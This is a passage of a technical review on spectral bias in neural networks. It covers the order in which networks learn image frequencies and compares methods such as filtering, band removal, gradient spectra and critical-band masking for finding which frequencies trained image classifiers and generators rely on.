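Spectral bias predicts that a network will learn the top row before the bottom row, but it predicts no difference between the columns. In the formulas that Basri et al. and Cao et al. use, the kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. The Fourier transform changes neither, because it is a rotation of the coordinates. If a program swapped the lowest and highest image frequencies in every picture, the kernel's values would stay the same and a fully connected network would learn just as fast. With inputs spread evenly in all directions, it would learn the brightness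 detector and the stripe detector at the same speed.

### The variance of natural images

Photographs aren't spread evenly in all directions, however, and this provides a separate reason for fine detail to come late. Linear regression shows it most simply. The model predicts $w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of the pixels, and the best weights are $w^*$. If $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the pixels vary and how they vary together, gradient descent changes the weights by

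$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(I-\eta C)(w_t-w^*)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the error in the weights by $1-\eta s$ along an eigenvector of $C$ in which the data have variance $s$. This is the equation from the kernel account, with $s$ in place of $\lambda$. If pictures hardly differ along some direction, a wrong weight there causes little error in the predictions, so gradient descent corrects it only slightly. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) starts from the same linear model, which it considers the most useful intuition for how networks learn.

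For images, the relevant directions are the Fourier waves. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) uses the fact that if a collection of images has the same statistics at every position, the waves are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix. The variance along each wave is then its average power, which in photographs falls with frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f^2$. Linear regression therefore takes about a thousand times as many steps to learn the weight of a wave with 64 cycles per image as the weight of a wave with 2.

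The number of training steps again grows as the square of a frequency, so the two mechanisms are easy to confuse. In the result of Basri and colleagues, the network causes this growth, and $k$ counts cycles around a circle of possible inputs. In linear regression on photographs, the photographs cause it, and $f$ counts cycles across a picture. Linear regression learns the stripe detector slowly because photographs contain few strong fine stripes. It would learn all the weights equally fast if the photographs were first whitened, meaning that every wave was rescaled to the same variance.

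A similar calculation applies to an extra high-pass channel like the one Cai and Li use. If a linear model receives a greyscale image and its high-pass residual, the residual multiplies the effective variance of each wave by $1+h^2$, where $h$ is the share of the wave's amplitude that the residual keeps. Since $h$ is at most 1 for a Gaussian blur, the channel at most doubles the speed of learning unless someone also scales it up, which is a small gain compared with a thousandfold gap.

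Learning is more complicated in networks with several layers, but it still depends on the data. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) derives the learning curves of convolutional networks that have no nonlinear steps and finds that the dataset sets a different effective learning rate for each frequency.

Low variance delays learning but doesn't prevent it, and an uneven spectrum can even help. Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell small patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases had been swapped between the two classes. Early in training it did equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones, which shows that it had begun to use phases as well. This result is about the order in which the network learns amplitudes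 and phases, not low and high image frequencies.

They then proved that when every direction has the same variance, a single artificial neuron needs more than about $N^3$ examples to distinguish two classes of $N$-pixel images that differ only in their phases. For a 16 by 16 patch, that is about 17 million examples. With a power-law spectrum like that of photographs, the number can grow almost in proportion to $N$. Edges depend on the alignment of phases, so the steep spectrum that slows the learning of fine waves may also help networks find edges sooner. Whitening the images could remove that benefit.

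### Networks that map position to colour

The two meanings of frequency coincide in a network that takes a pixel's position as input and returns the colour there, so that the trained network stores one picture. How fast the output changes with the input is then how fast the picture changes from place to place. The sine-wave experiments by Rahaman and colleagues are a one-dimensional version of this setting. Here spectral bias directly predicts a blurred picture that sharpens as training goes on. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that in many such fits the high-frequency error stays noticeable even after the total loss has stopped falling.

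The choice of loss can reverse the order in which a network learns frequencies. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained the same network with three different losses to reproduce a sum of waves with frequencies 1, 6 and 36. With squared error, the network learned frequencies 1 and 6 before 36. With a loss that came from an energy formula for a physical equation and contained the first derivative of the output, frequency 36 improved about as quickly as the others. With a loss that contained the second derivative, the network learned frequency 36 first, while its error on frequency 1 remained large.

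Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency. The loss with second derivatives therefore weights the error in each wave by the fourth power of its frequency, so an error at frequency 36 counts about 1.7 million times as much as one at frequency 1. The energy-based loss weights the error by the square of the frequency, which reduces that ratio to about 1,300. Feng and colleagues also give the network ready-made waves of many frequencies to select from, which speeds up the learning of fine detail in their tests, including image reconstruction.

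### Image classifiers

A classifier takes a whole picture as its input, so function frequency and image frequency are separate quantities. Function frequency is hard to measure because real images fill only a small, irregularly shaped part of the space of possible pictures. Rahaman and colleagues illustrated the effect of that shape by placing inputs along a flower-shaped curve in a plane. The more petals the curve had, the more easily a network learned functions that oscillated quickly along it, because a function that changes slowly across the plane can change quickly along a curve that keeps turning back and forth.

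*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) introduced two ways to measure function frequency in modern classifiers. The first extends the noisy-label test of Rahaman and colleagues to ten classes. The researchers computed the overall magnitude of each CIFAR-10 image's pixel values and evaluated a sine wave at that point. The wave's height set how far the label moved from the correct class toward an equal share for every class. A low-frequency wave gave similar images similar labels, while a high-frequency wave could give them quite different labels.

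They trained a new network on each set of altered labels. On held-out pictures, they measured its error against both the clean labels and labels altered in the same way. If the error against the clean labels was larger, the network had learned the noise.

The networks learned noise of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not learn the highest-frequency noise in 250 passes through the data. All six designs tested on CIFAR-10 showed this bias toward low frequencies. Wider networks showed less of it and learned noise of a given frequency more readily.

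The second method needs no retraining. The researchers took two held-out pictures and blended one into the other in small steps, usually making a series of 50 to 100 images. They ran the classifier on every image and took the Fourier transform of the class probabilities along the series. To measure how abruptly the output changed, they calculated the share of the transform above a fixed cutoff frequency. They used 200 pairs of pictures within each of the ten classes and 200 across each of the 45 pairs of classes.

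During training on CIFAR-10, function frequency rose along paths between classes and fell along paths within a class. The most accurate classifiers had the widest gap. More training data, better data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures) and retraining a network on its own predictions all raised accuracy and widened the gap. A good classifier seems to change its answer sharply at a boundary between classes, such as cats and dogs, but hardly at all from one cat to another. This pattern is more specific than a general preference for low frequencies.

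Ten networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, gave similar but less regular results. The gap widened during training, but function frequency within classes fell for some networks and rose for others. Function frequency was higher in classes with more varied pictures. Blended pictures look like double exposures, so both sets of results partly describe how the classifier behaves on unrealistic images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that future work use paths closer to real photographs.

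Another experiment connects function frequency with image frequency. The researchers kept the function frequency of the label noise fixed but made the noise depend on how strongly a picture contained one particular Fourier wave. They repeated this with waves of different image frequencies to find where a classifier learned the noise most readily. The classifier was most sensitive to low image frequencies, except the very lowest, which is average brightness. The experiment measures how easily a network learns noise along each wave during training, and does not directly show which bands a trained classifier uses to recognise objects.

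Fridovich-Keil and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Networks learn faster where training examples lie close together. Low image frequencies are common in photographs, so noise along those waves has more examples to reveal its shape.
- High-frequency waves have smaller amplitudes in photographs, which is the variance mechanism.
- Convolutional networks may favour low image frequencies whatever data they train on.

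They do not settle on a cause and add that several effects may contribute. The first two explanations depend on the images and the third on the design of the network. Training the same network on whitened images would help to separate them. If the preference for low image frequencies remained, the design would be the more likely cause.

### Image generators

Many image generators learn to turn a noisy picture into a clean one, so image frequency matters in both the input and the output. A function that copies a picture unchanged is linear, yet it reproduces all the fine detail. Fine detail in the output therefore doesn't require a high function frequency. The theory of Basri and colleagues and Cao and colleagues doesn't by itself explain why a generator would produce too little fine detail.

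The variance mechanism applies more directly. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) analyses simple denoising models. Suppose that the model multiplies the noisy input along one direction by a weight $w$, and that in this direction the clean images have mean zero and variance $s$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The best weight is $s/(s+\sigma^2)$, and gradient descent approaches it at a rate proportional to $s+\sigma^2$.

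How strongly image variance affects learning speed therefore depends on the amount of noise. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, a direction with variance 1 is learned about 90 times as fast as one with variance 0.001. With $\sigma^2=1$, it is learned only twice as fast. In photographs, the low-variance directions are the high frequencies, so these fall furthest behind when the image is almost clean, which is when fine detail is easiest to see.

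Function frequency may also matter. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a formula for the output of networks that restore damaged images. Averaging the formula's output over small random changes to its input removes high function frequencies, and this brought the output 1 to 3 decibels closer to that of real networks.

*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues, 2026) compares the power spectrum of real ImageNet photographs with that of images from a flow-matching generator that works directly on pixels. In flow matching, a network learns to recover a real picture from a blend of that picture and random noise. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and moves towards the network's prediction in small steps. The generated images had around 20% too much power below about 0.1 cycles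 per pixel. At high frequencies they had too little, and the shortfall grew to nearly 60% at the Nyquist limit.

Degeorge and colleagues cite Rahaman and colleagues for the claim that networks learn low frequencies first, but they attribute the problem to the loss. Low frequencies hold most of a photograph's energy, so large low-frequency errors dominate the squared pixel error early in training. Degeorge and colleagues therefore added a second loss that compares Fourier coefficients and compresses large errors with a logarithm, so that strong frequencies count for less. Their final method starts with this frequency loss and gradually switches to the pixel loss.

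They judged the results by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The table gives their smallest model's scores on 256-pixel images, with the usual technique for steering each image towards its class.

| Training loss | FID after 80 epochs | FID after 320 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel loss | 8.44 | 4.11 |
| Frequency loss | 6.82 | 4.23 |
| Frequency loss first, then pixel loss | 7.05 | 3.95 |
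| Pixel loss first, then frequency loss | 8.52 | 4.30 |

The frequency loss helped early and then fell slightly behind the pixel loss, and the order of the two losses mattered. For a much larger model, the final gain was small, from 2.21 to 2.13 after 750,000 steps. The network's design was the same throughout, so much of the early delay must come from how squared pixel error weights the frequencies.

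Degeorge and colleagues say that the origin of the bias is still an open question, as is why the frequency loss stalls when used alone. They suspect that it stalls because it does not account for phase, which determines where edges appear. But their formula takes the difference between complex Fourier coefficients, and that difference depends on phase.

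## How can one tell which image frequencies a trained network uses?

To find out which frequencies a trained network depends on, researchers remove or disturb some of the frequencies in an image and observe how the network's answers change, or calculate how they would change. The order in which the network learned frequencies isn't enough to determine this. These tests and calculations measure different things and sometimes give conflicting results. Researchers also place the border between low and high frequencies at very different points.

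### Filtering the test images

The simplest way to tell is to train a network on ordinary pictures and test it on filtered ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues did this in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), using a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and split the test pictures into low- and high-frequency parts with a hard cutoff at 12 cycles per image. They show eight pictures that the network classified correctly when given the whole picture or only the high-frequency part, but misclassified when given only the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. Wang and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can exploit detail that people can't perceive.

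Eight selected pictures can't show how common this is. A more general difficulty is that the network was not trained on filtered pictures, so it may fail on them either because it relies on the missing frequencies or because they look unlike anything in its training data.

A filter that removes all frequencies above a hard cutoff also distorts sharp edges. The remaining waves overshoot by about 9% of the brightness step on each side, and fading ripples follow. At a border between brightness 10 and 200, this adds an error of about 17 levels to areas that were flat. A Gaussian blur causes no ripples, but it has no definite cutoff. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* that earlier studies used such blurs to steer networks towards low frequencies, and so left in part of the middle range that people use to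 recognise objects.

A drop in accuracy on filtered pictures does not show that the filter removed the information needed to identify the objects. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with a penalty on sensitivity to middle and high frequencies. When they removed everything above 5 cycles per image from the test pictures, the ordinary network classified 18.6% of them correctly and the penalised network 78.3%. The filtered pictures therefore still held enough information to identify most of the objects, but the ordinary network had not learned to work from it alone.

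### Where "high" begins

Wang and colleagues describe high frequencies as almost imperceptible, while Cai and Li describe them as object outlines. Much of this disagreement comes from the cutoff between low and high frequencies. A radius of 12 on a 32-pixel-wide image is 0.375 cycles per pixel, or three quarters of the Nyquist limit. On a 224-pixel-wide image, the same frequency corresponds to a radius of 84.

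The high-pass residual of Cai and Li starts much lower. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ halves a wave's amplitude at about $0.187/\sigma$ cycles per pixel, and the residual keeps more than half of every faster wave. Cai and Li give the size of their neighbourhood, 5 by 5 pixels, but not the value of $\sigma$. A common default comes from OpenCV's *Image Filtering*, the manual of a widely used image-processing library. For a neighbourhood $k$ pixels wide, it sets

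$$\sigma = 0.3\left(\frac{k-1}{2}-1\right)+0.8$$

which gives 1.1 for $k=5$. On the assumption that Cai and Li used this value, their half-amplitude point is 0.17 cycles per pixel, or about 5.5 cycles across a CIFAR-10 picture.

The band from 5.5 to 12 cycles is therefore high-frequency for one group and low-frequency for the other. If power falls as $1/f^2$, waves above 5.5 cycles hold about 41% of the energy in a 32-pixel picture, excluding average brightness, and waves above 12 cycles hold about 14%. The table converts the cutoffs of several papers to the same units and gives the half-amplitude point for the residuals.

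| Work | What counts as high | Cycles per pixel | Cycles across 32 pixels | Cycles across 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Beyond radius 12 on 32-pixel images | 0.375 | 12 | 84 |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | Outer third of the radius | 0.333 | 10.7 | 75 |
| Shao and colleagues | Top octave of 224-pixel images | 0.25 | 8 | 56 |
| Cai and Li | Residual of a 5 × 5 blur, $\sigma$ assumed to be 1.1 | 0.17 | 5.5 | 38 |
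| *Frequency Domain Image Translation* | Beyond radius 21 on 256-pixel images | 0.082 | 2.6 | 18 |
| *Frequency Domain Image Translation* | Residual of a 21 × 21 blur, $\sigma$ assumed to be 3.5 | 0.054 | 1.7 | 12 |

The highest cutoff is seven times the lowest. People rely on the range from 28 to 56 cycles on a 224-pixel picture to recognise objects. That whole range counts as low-frequency under the cutoff at the top of the table, but as high-frequency under the two at the bottom. The recognisable buildings in the high-frequency pictures in *Frequency Domain Image Translation* are therefore unsurprising.

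Image size also makes the term "high frequency" ambiguous, because 12 cycles per image counts as high in CIFAR-10 but is well below the range that people use in a 224-pixel photograph.

### Retraining on filtered images

Another experiment trains a new network on one frequency band alone, to see whether that band contains enough information to tell the classes apart. Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images at 12 cycles, rescaled each part to the normal range of pixel values and tested the resulting networks on ordinary pictures. The network trained on low frequencies got 97.9% of its training pictures and 75.2% of the test pictures right. The network trained on high frequencies got 98.0% of its training pictures right but only 10.0% of the test pictures, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

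They take this as evidence that the link between low frequencies and the label generalises better. However, a network trained only on high frequencies has never seen the low frequencies that make up most of an ordinary picture, so ordinary pictures are as foreign to it as filtered pictures are to an ordinary network. It could score 10% even if that band contains a lot of useful information. A fairer test of the high frequencies would use high-frequency pictures for both training and testing.

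Filtered pictures also have low contrast. If a band holds 1% of a picture's energy, its amplitude is a tenth of the original's, so restoring the usual contrast multiplies everything in the band by ten, including camera noise and traces of JPEG compression. Without rescaling, the picture is nearly blank and the network has little to learn from. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on only the middle or only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10, and these reached about 33% and 15% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, which they attribute to the small amount of energy in those bands. When they trained networks on whole pictures and penalized sensitivity to frequencies outside the middle or the high band, accuracy was 90.6% and 93.5%.

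Retraining produces a new network, so it can show what information a frequency band offers, but not whether the original network used it.

### Removing one band at a time

In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang removed one ring of the Fourier plane from each test image, left the higher and lower frequencies intact, and ran the trained network on the result without retraining it. The drop in accuracy measures the ring's importance to the network. They tested three families of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, house numbers, animals from ImageNet and faces.

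To avoid hand-picked cutoffs, they sized the rings to hold equal shares of each dataset's energy, using five rings for the 32-pixel pictures and ten for the 160-pixel ones. But they define a wave's energy as the magnitude of its Fourier coefficient, not the square of the magnitude. If amplitude falls as $1/f$, the number of waves at each radius grows just fast enough to cancel the fall, and the rings come out about equally wide in cycles. On a 160-pixel picture, a ring from 1 to 8 cycles would then hold about twenty times as much squared magnitude as one from 72 to 80.

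The most damaging ring varied with the dataset. It was the third or fourth of the five rings on CIFAR-10, the second or third on house numbers, and generally among the lowest on animals and faces. Changing the network affected the size of the effect but had little influence on its pattern, so Abello and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes more from the data than from the networks.

Abello and colleagues also divided the loss of accuracy by the distortion, measured as mean squared pixel error. The middle and higher rings had the highest ratios in all four datasets, and they suggested the name "mid-frequency" bias. But by Parseval's theorem, the distortion is proportional to the energy removed, which shrinks quickly towards the outer rings. A ring with a twentieth of another ring's energy has a higher ratio if removing it causes more than a twentieth of the other's accuracy loss. They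 acknowledge that on animals and faces the ratio rose because distortion fell faster than the accuracy loss.

Removing one band at a time can also fail to show which frequencies a network uses. The outline of a dog usually appears in several neighbouring bands, because a sharp edge spreads its energy over many frequencies. A network that uses the outline from two bands may do almost as well with either one missing, and each would then look unimportant.

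Nor do the bands stay apart inside a network. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, illustrate this by squaring the sum of two waves:

$$(\cos at+\cos bt)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2at+\tfrac12\cos 2bt+\cos (a+b)t+\cos (a-b)t$$

Squaring the sum of two waves of 10 and 12 cycles produces new waves of 2, 20, 22 and 24 cycles. Any nonlinear step in a network mixes frequencies in a similar way, so the effect of one frequency band depends on which others are present.

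Karantzas and colleagues let a program choose the frequencies instead of using rings. They trained a network on greyscale pictures from five ImageNet classes and then fixed its parameters. For each test picture, the program learned a mask, which gives every wave a weight. It made the weights as small as possible while keeping the network's error the same. The resulting masks kept very few waves. The masked pictures looked to people like patches of texture, yet the network still classified them correctly. When the researchers kept only the waves that the mask had discarded, people could recognise the pictures, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%.

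This evidence that networks and people use different frequencies is weaker than it seems, because the program had the correct label while it fitted each mask. The masks differed so much between classes that a simple linear classifier could sort them by class, so a mask may itself supply part of the answer. A mask can show that a few waves are enough to produce the right label, but not that the network normally depends on those waves.

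### The Fourier spectrum of the gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues avoid filtered pictures altogether. They calculate the gradient of the network's error with respect to its input, which lists how much the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Because the Fourier transform is a rotation of the coordinates, the transform of this list gives the error's response to a slight change in each wave. With $G(u,v)$ for the transformed gradient, the share of the total at radius $k$ is

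$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1}|G(u,v)|^2}$$

These shares were averaged over 1,000 pictures per dataset. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on house numbers were most sensitive to low ones. Networks trained on ImageNet responded to a wide range of frequencies, most strongly to those in the middle, though the pattern varied with the network's design.

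The gradient spectrum measures how strongly a network's output responds to tiny changes in a picture, not how much the network uses what the picture already contains. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to a wave of 2 cycles and a wave of 64 cycles. The gradient is the same for both, but in a typical photograph the slower wave is about 32 times as strong, so it contributes about 32 times as much to the output. The gradient spectrum therefore overstates how much the classifier relies on fine detail.

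The choice of bands can exaggerate this further, because the outer rings contain more waves. Suppose a network is equally sensitive to every wave out to 112 cycles. If a researcher cuts the radius into three equal parts, as Krishnamachari and colleagues do for their penalties, the low, middle and high bands receive 11%, 33% and 56% of the sensitivity. With octaves, the top one alone receives 75%. In a photograph with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, by contrast, the three equal parts hold about 77%, 15% and 9% of the energy, and every octave holds the same amount.

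Shao and colleagues use a related method based on adversarial attacks. An attack calculates a small change to a picture, often too faint for people to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. They limited the change to 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel and measured its energy in each octave, reasoning that such a limited attack would concentrate on the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. In all their networks the energy rose towards the high frequencies, but higher octaves also contain more waves. They compared each network with an ordinary one, which removes much of this effect.

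Adversarial attacks don't provide an independent check on the gradient, because the usual algorithms follow the gradient to build the change to the image. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of attacks closely resemble the gradient spectra of the networks they target.

### Adding noise to one band

Critical-band masking adds noise to one frequency band at a time without removing any of the image's own frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues used it to test 14 people and 76 networks on low-contrast ImageNet photographs, with noise at four strengths, each double the last. For each of seven frequency bands, they found the noise level that reduced an observer's accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to these levels and took its width at half height as the observer's bandwidth.

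The bandwidth was 1.00 octave for people, but for the networks it ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a set of patches) to 5.98 octaves for a convolutional network. Noise therefore disrupted the networks at frequencies both lower and higher than those people are sensitive to.

The fitted width depends on more than frequency. A network that barely passes 50% on clean pictures drops below that threshold with little noise in any band, so it can appear sensitive to every frequency. Low contrast also made the task harder. Before the researchers adjusted the pixel values to match ImageNet's average and spread, only 20 of the 76 networks passed 50% without noise. Most of the networks had never seen such noise in training, so masking has the same problem as other tests that use unfamiliar pictures. Noise can even disrupt a network through a band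 that normally gives it no useful information.

Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results even in people. This would happen if people could switch to another frequency band when their usual one is missing but couldn't ignore noise in the usual one. It would also explain why people can recognise CIFAR-10 pictures, which lack the frequencies that matter most in the masking test.

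One study compared networks' frequency-sensitivity curves with their shape bias, the share of pictures that an observer classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin. People score 0.99, and most of the networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Networks with a narrower frequency band tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the differences in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together explained 51%.

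The link with robustness to adversarial attacks was weaker, and only peak sensitivity was significantly related to robustness across all the networks. In a series of adversarially trained networks, which learned from images altered by attacks, the three properties explained 66% of the differences in robustness. But the series had only ten networks, all of one design and each trained at a different strength, and three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the differences among ten networks by chance.

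Within the series, stronger adversarial training made networks more robust and widened their band, taking them further from people. This is Subramanian and colleagues' only evidence from changing a network, and it counts against their suggestion that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust. They base that suggestion on people, who have a narrow band and resist adversarial attacks. Shao and colleagues later trained networks to favour the range that people use, which didn't improve robustness and sometimes reduced it.

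Using the gradient method, Krishnamachari and colleagues found instead that adversarial training concentrates a network's sensitivity in the low frequencies. Both results can be true. Gradient spectra measure each frequency's share of the total sensitivity, so they shift downwards if the network becomes relatively more sensitive to low frequencies. Masking identifies every band in which a fixed amount of noise impairs the network, so it can find a wider band in the same network if the middle frequencies remain vulnerable.

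Tests of newer networks have weakened the claim that every network has a much wider band than people. *VFA* (Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) reports results of the masking test for more than 1,200 networks. Larger networks had narrower bands, as did those trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Several had bands close to the human width, and one, a version of BEiT-V2, matched the human curve.

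Networks with narrower bands also tended to be more accurate on 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues call this correlation of −0.4 strong, but it accounts for only 16% of the variation between networks. Network size and training data could explain both the narrower bands and the higher accuracy. The two tests also overlap, because twelve of the 17 sets vary image quality through changes such as noise and blur, and a network that withstands noise in the masking test should have an advantage on some of them.

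## Do image classifiers neglect high frequencies or depend on them?

Some researchers have found that image classifiers depend on high-frequency detail that people barely notice, while others have found that classifiers neglect this detail even where it would help them. Both sides have used CIFAR-10, so the choice of dataset can't fully explain the disagreement. Part of it comes from where each group puts the cutoff between low and high frequencies, and much of the rest comes from which frequencies separate the classes in the training data.

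### Networks that fail without fine detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked whether classifiers learn what objects are or only patterns that happen to accompany them in one dataset. They made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. For the low-pass copy, they removed every wave above 11 cycles per image (0.34 cycles per pixel). For the other, they deleted each wave with a probability of 10%, using the same random pattern of deletions for every picture. People could still easily recognise the objects in both copies. Jo and Bengio trained a 200-layer convolutional network separately on the original and on each copy, then tested it on all three versions. The table gives the error rates.

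| Trained on | Tested on originals | Tested on low-pass copy | Tested on randomly thinned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass copy | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly thinned copy | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three together | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The error rate of the ordinary network, which was trained on the original pictures, rose by 18 percentage points when the fine waves were removed. The network trained on low-pass pictures, which contain no fine waves, did almost as well on the originals as the ordinary network. Both networks were tested on an unfamiliar kind of picture, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why only the ordinary network did badly. It had come to rely on waves beyond 11 cycles.

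The network didn't need the high frequencies, however. One trained and tested on low-pass images had an error of 7.1%, against 5.2% for one trained and tested on the originals. Removing the high frequencies therefore raised the error by about two points when the network was trained without them, and by 18 points when it was trained with them.

Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network anything deeper about objects, and compared it to adversarial training, which protects a network mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. A 92-layer network had nearly the same gaps, so depth hardly mattered.

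In the randomly thinned pictures, deleting a tenth of the waves across all frequencies more than doubled the ordinary network's error, which suggests that the network doesn't depend only on fine detail. Jo and Bengio therefore draw a conclusion about image statistics in general. They used a very different cutoff for a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, where they kept only waves up to 4.25 cycles per image. This keeps about 6% of the waves in a 32-pixel picture and removes many that would count as middle or even low frequency elsewhere. An ordinary network's error rose from 1.9% to 8.3% on these pictures, while a network trained on them reached 4.9%.

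### Eight pictures and the whole test set

The most striking cases of dependence are the eight CIFAR-10 images that Wang and colleagues selected. Their network classified these images correctly when given only the frequencies above 12 cycles, and incorrectly when given only the remaining frequencies. Lin, Gao and Sang ran the same kind of test on the whole CIFAR-10 test set in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022), using a network that scored 95.4% on unfiltered images.

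| Cutoff (cycles per image) | Accuracy with only the waves up to the cutoff | Accuracy with only the waves beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 41.0% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 11.4% |

At a cutoff of 12, the low-frequency part is enough to classify most pictures correctly, while the high-frequency part does little better than guessing among ten classes. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-18, which Wang and colleagues had used, and got 83.0% accuracy from the low-frequency part and 23.6% from the high-frequency part. In that network, at most about one picture in six could behave like the eight pictures.

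The same table supports dependence on high frequencies if "high" starts at 4 cycles. The network scored 82.3% without the waves up to 4 cycles, although these hold about half the energy of a typical photograph, and 15.9% with those waves alone. Most of its accuracy comes from the band between 4 and 12 cycles. Most of that band counts as high under Cai and Li's residual, and all of it counts as low under Wang and colleagues' cutoff, so the same result can support either neglect or dependence.

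### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Wang and colleagues used their eight pictures to build a general argument that a network can't always be both accurate and robust to adversarial attack. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ a picture, $x_l$ its low-frequency part and $y$ the label people give it. The network is accurate on $x$ if $f(x)=y$. It is robust on $x$ if it also outputs $y$ for every altered picture within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

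The argument assumes that people perceive only $x_l$, so they would also label $x_l$ as $y$, and that the network gives different answers to $x$ and $x_l$ for at least one picture. If the network is right about $x$, it must be wrong about $x_l$. If $x_l$ is also less than $\varepsilon$ from $x$, then $x_l$ is a successful attack, so the network can't be both accurate and robust on that picture.

The argument is valid, but it covers only one network and one picture. It shows that a network isn't robust to losing fine detail if that loss changes its answer. It doesn't rule out an accurate network without this weakness, since a different network could answer $y$ to both $x$ and $x_l$ and so be accurate and also resist this particular change. Wang and colleagues offer the argument as one explanation among others for the trade-off that researchers observe in practice.

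The argument also requires $x_l$ to stay within a set distance of the original picture. Their adversarial training used the usual limit, which allows each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. A hard cutoff can exceed this limit, because the ripples it creates beside a strong border can reach about 17 levels. The argument therefore doesn't apply to pictures with such borders. Real attacks do succeed within the limit, but by some change other than removing the fine waves.

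The assumption about people is the weakest part of the argument. The mathematics only requires that people give $x$ and $x_l$ the same label, which is plausible for ten CIFAR-10 classes and a cutoff of 12. The broader claim that people perceive only low frequencies is wrong. People looking at a hybrid image up close see the photograph in the high band. In the masking experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, people relied mainly on 28 to 56 cycles per image, and noise in much lower frequency bands barely changed their accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues also cite a study by Lieber and others in which people used even higher frequencies to distinguish patches of texture.

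The assumption is partly right, because noise in very fine detail disrupts networks much more than it disrupts people. But that detail lies well above the frequencies that most papers on object outlines refer to.

Wang and colleagues found limits to the assumption when they moved from classifying small pictures to detecting objects in larger ones. They split 5,000 photographs into low- and high-frequency parts, with a hard cutoff at 128 cycles, and measured a detector's mean average precision, a standard score where higher is better. The detector scored 35.6% on the full photographs, 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. They acknowledged that some of the blurred objects, especially small ones, would be unclear to people too. In 1,684 of the photographs, however, the detector did better on some objects after the fine detail was removed, and they could see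 no reason why.

They also tried to make a classifier ignore fine detail without retraining it. They smoothed the filters in its first layer by adding to each weight a multiple of its neighbours. The strongest smoothing cut accuracy on clean pictures from 85.6% to 63.1%, but raised accuracy under a standard attack of about 8 levels per pixel only from 0.3% to 8.6%. Adversarial training gave 70.7% on clean pictures and 40.3% under the same attack. If the first layer's sensitivity to fine detail were the main cause of the weakness, smoothing should have recovered more accuracy under attack.

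### Networks that learn coarse structure first

Some of the evidence for neglect comes from the same paper. Wang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with shuffled labels, and tested both throughout training on low-pass copies of the training pictures. After one pass through the data, the network with correct labels classified about 40% of the pictures correctly from the waves up to 4 cycles. The network with shuffled labels learned almost nothing from those waves, and it needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy.

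Wang and colleagues conjecture that people label pictures by their coarse content, so low frequencies predict the label more reliably and reduce the error fastest. Networks would also learn low-frequency waves faster because these have large amplitudes in photographs, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

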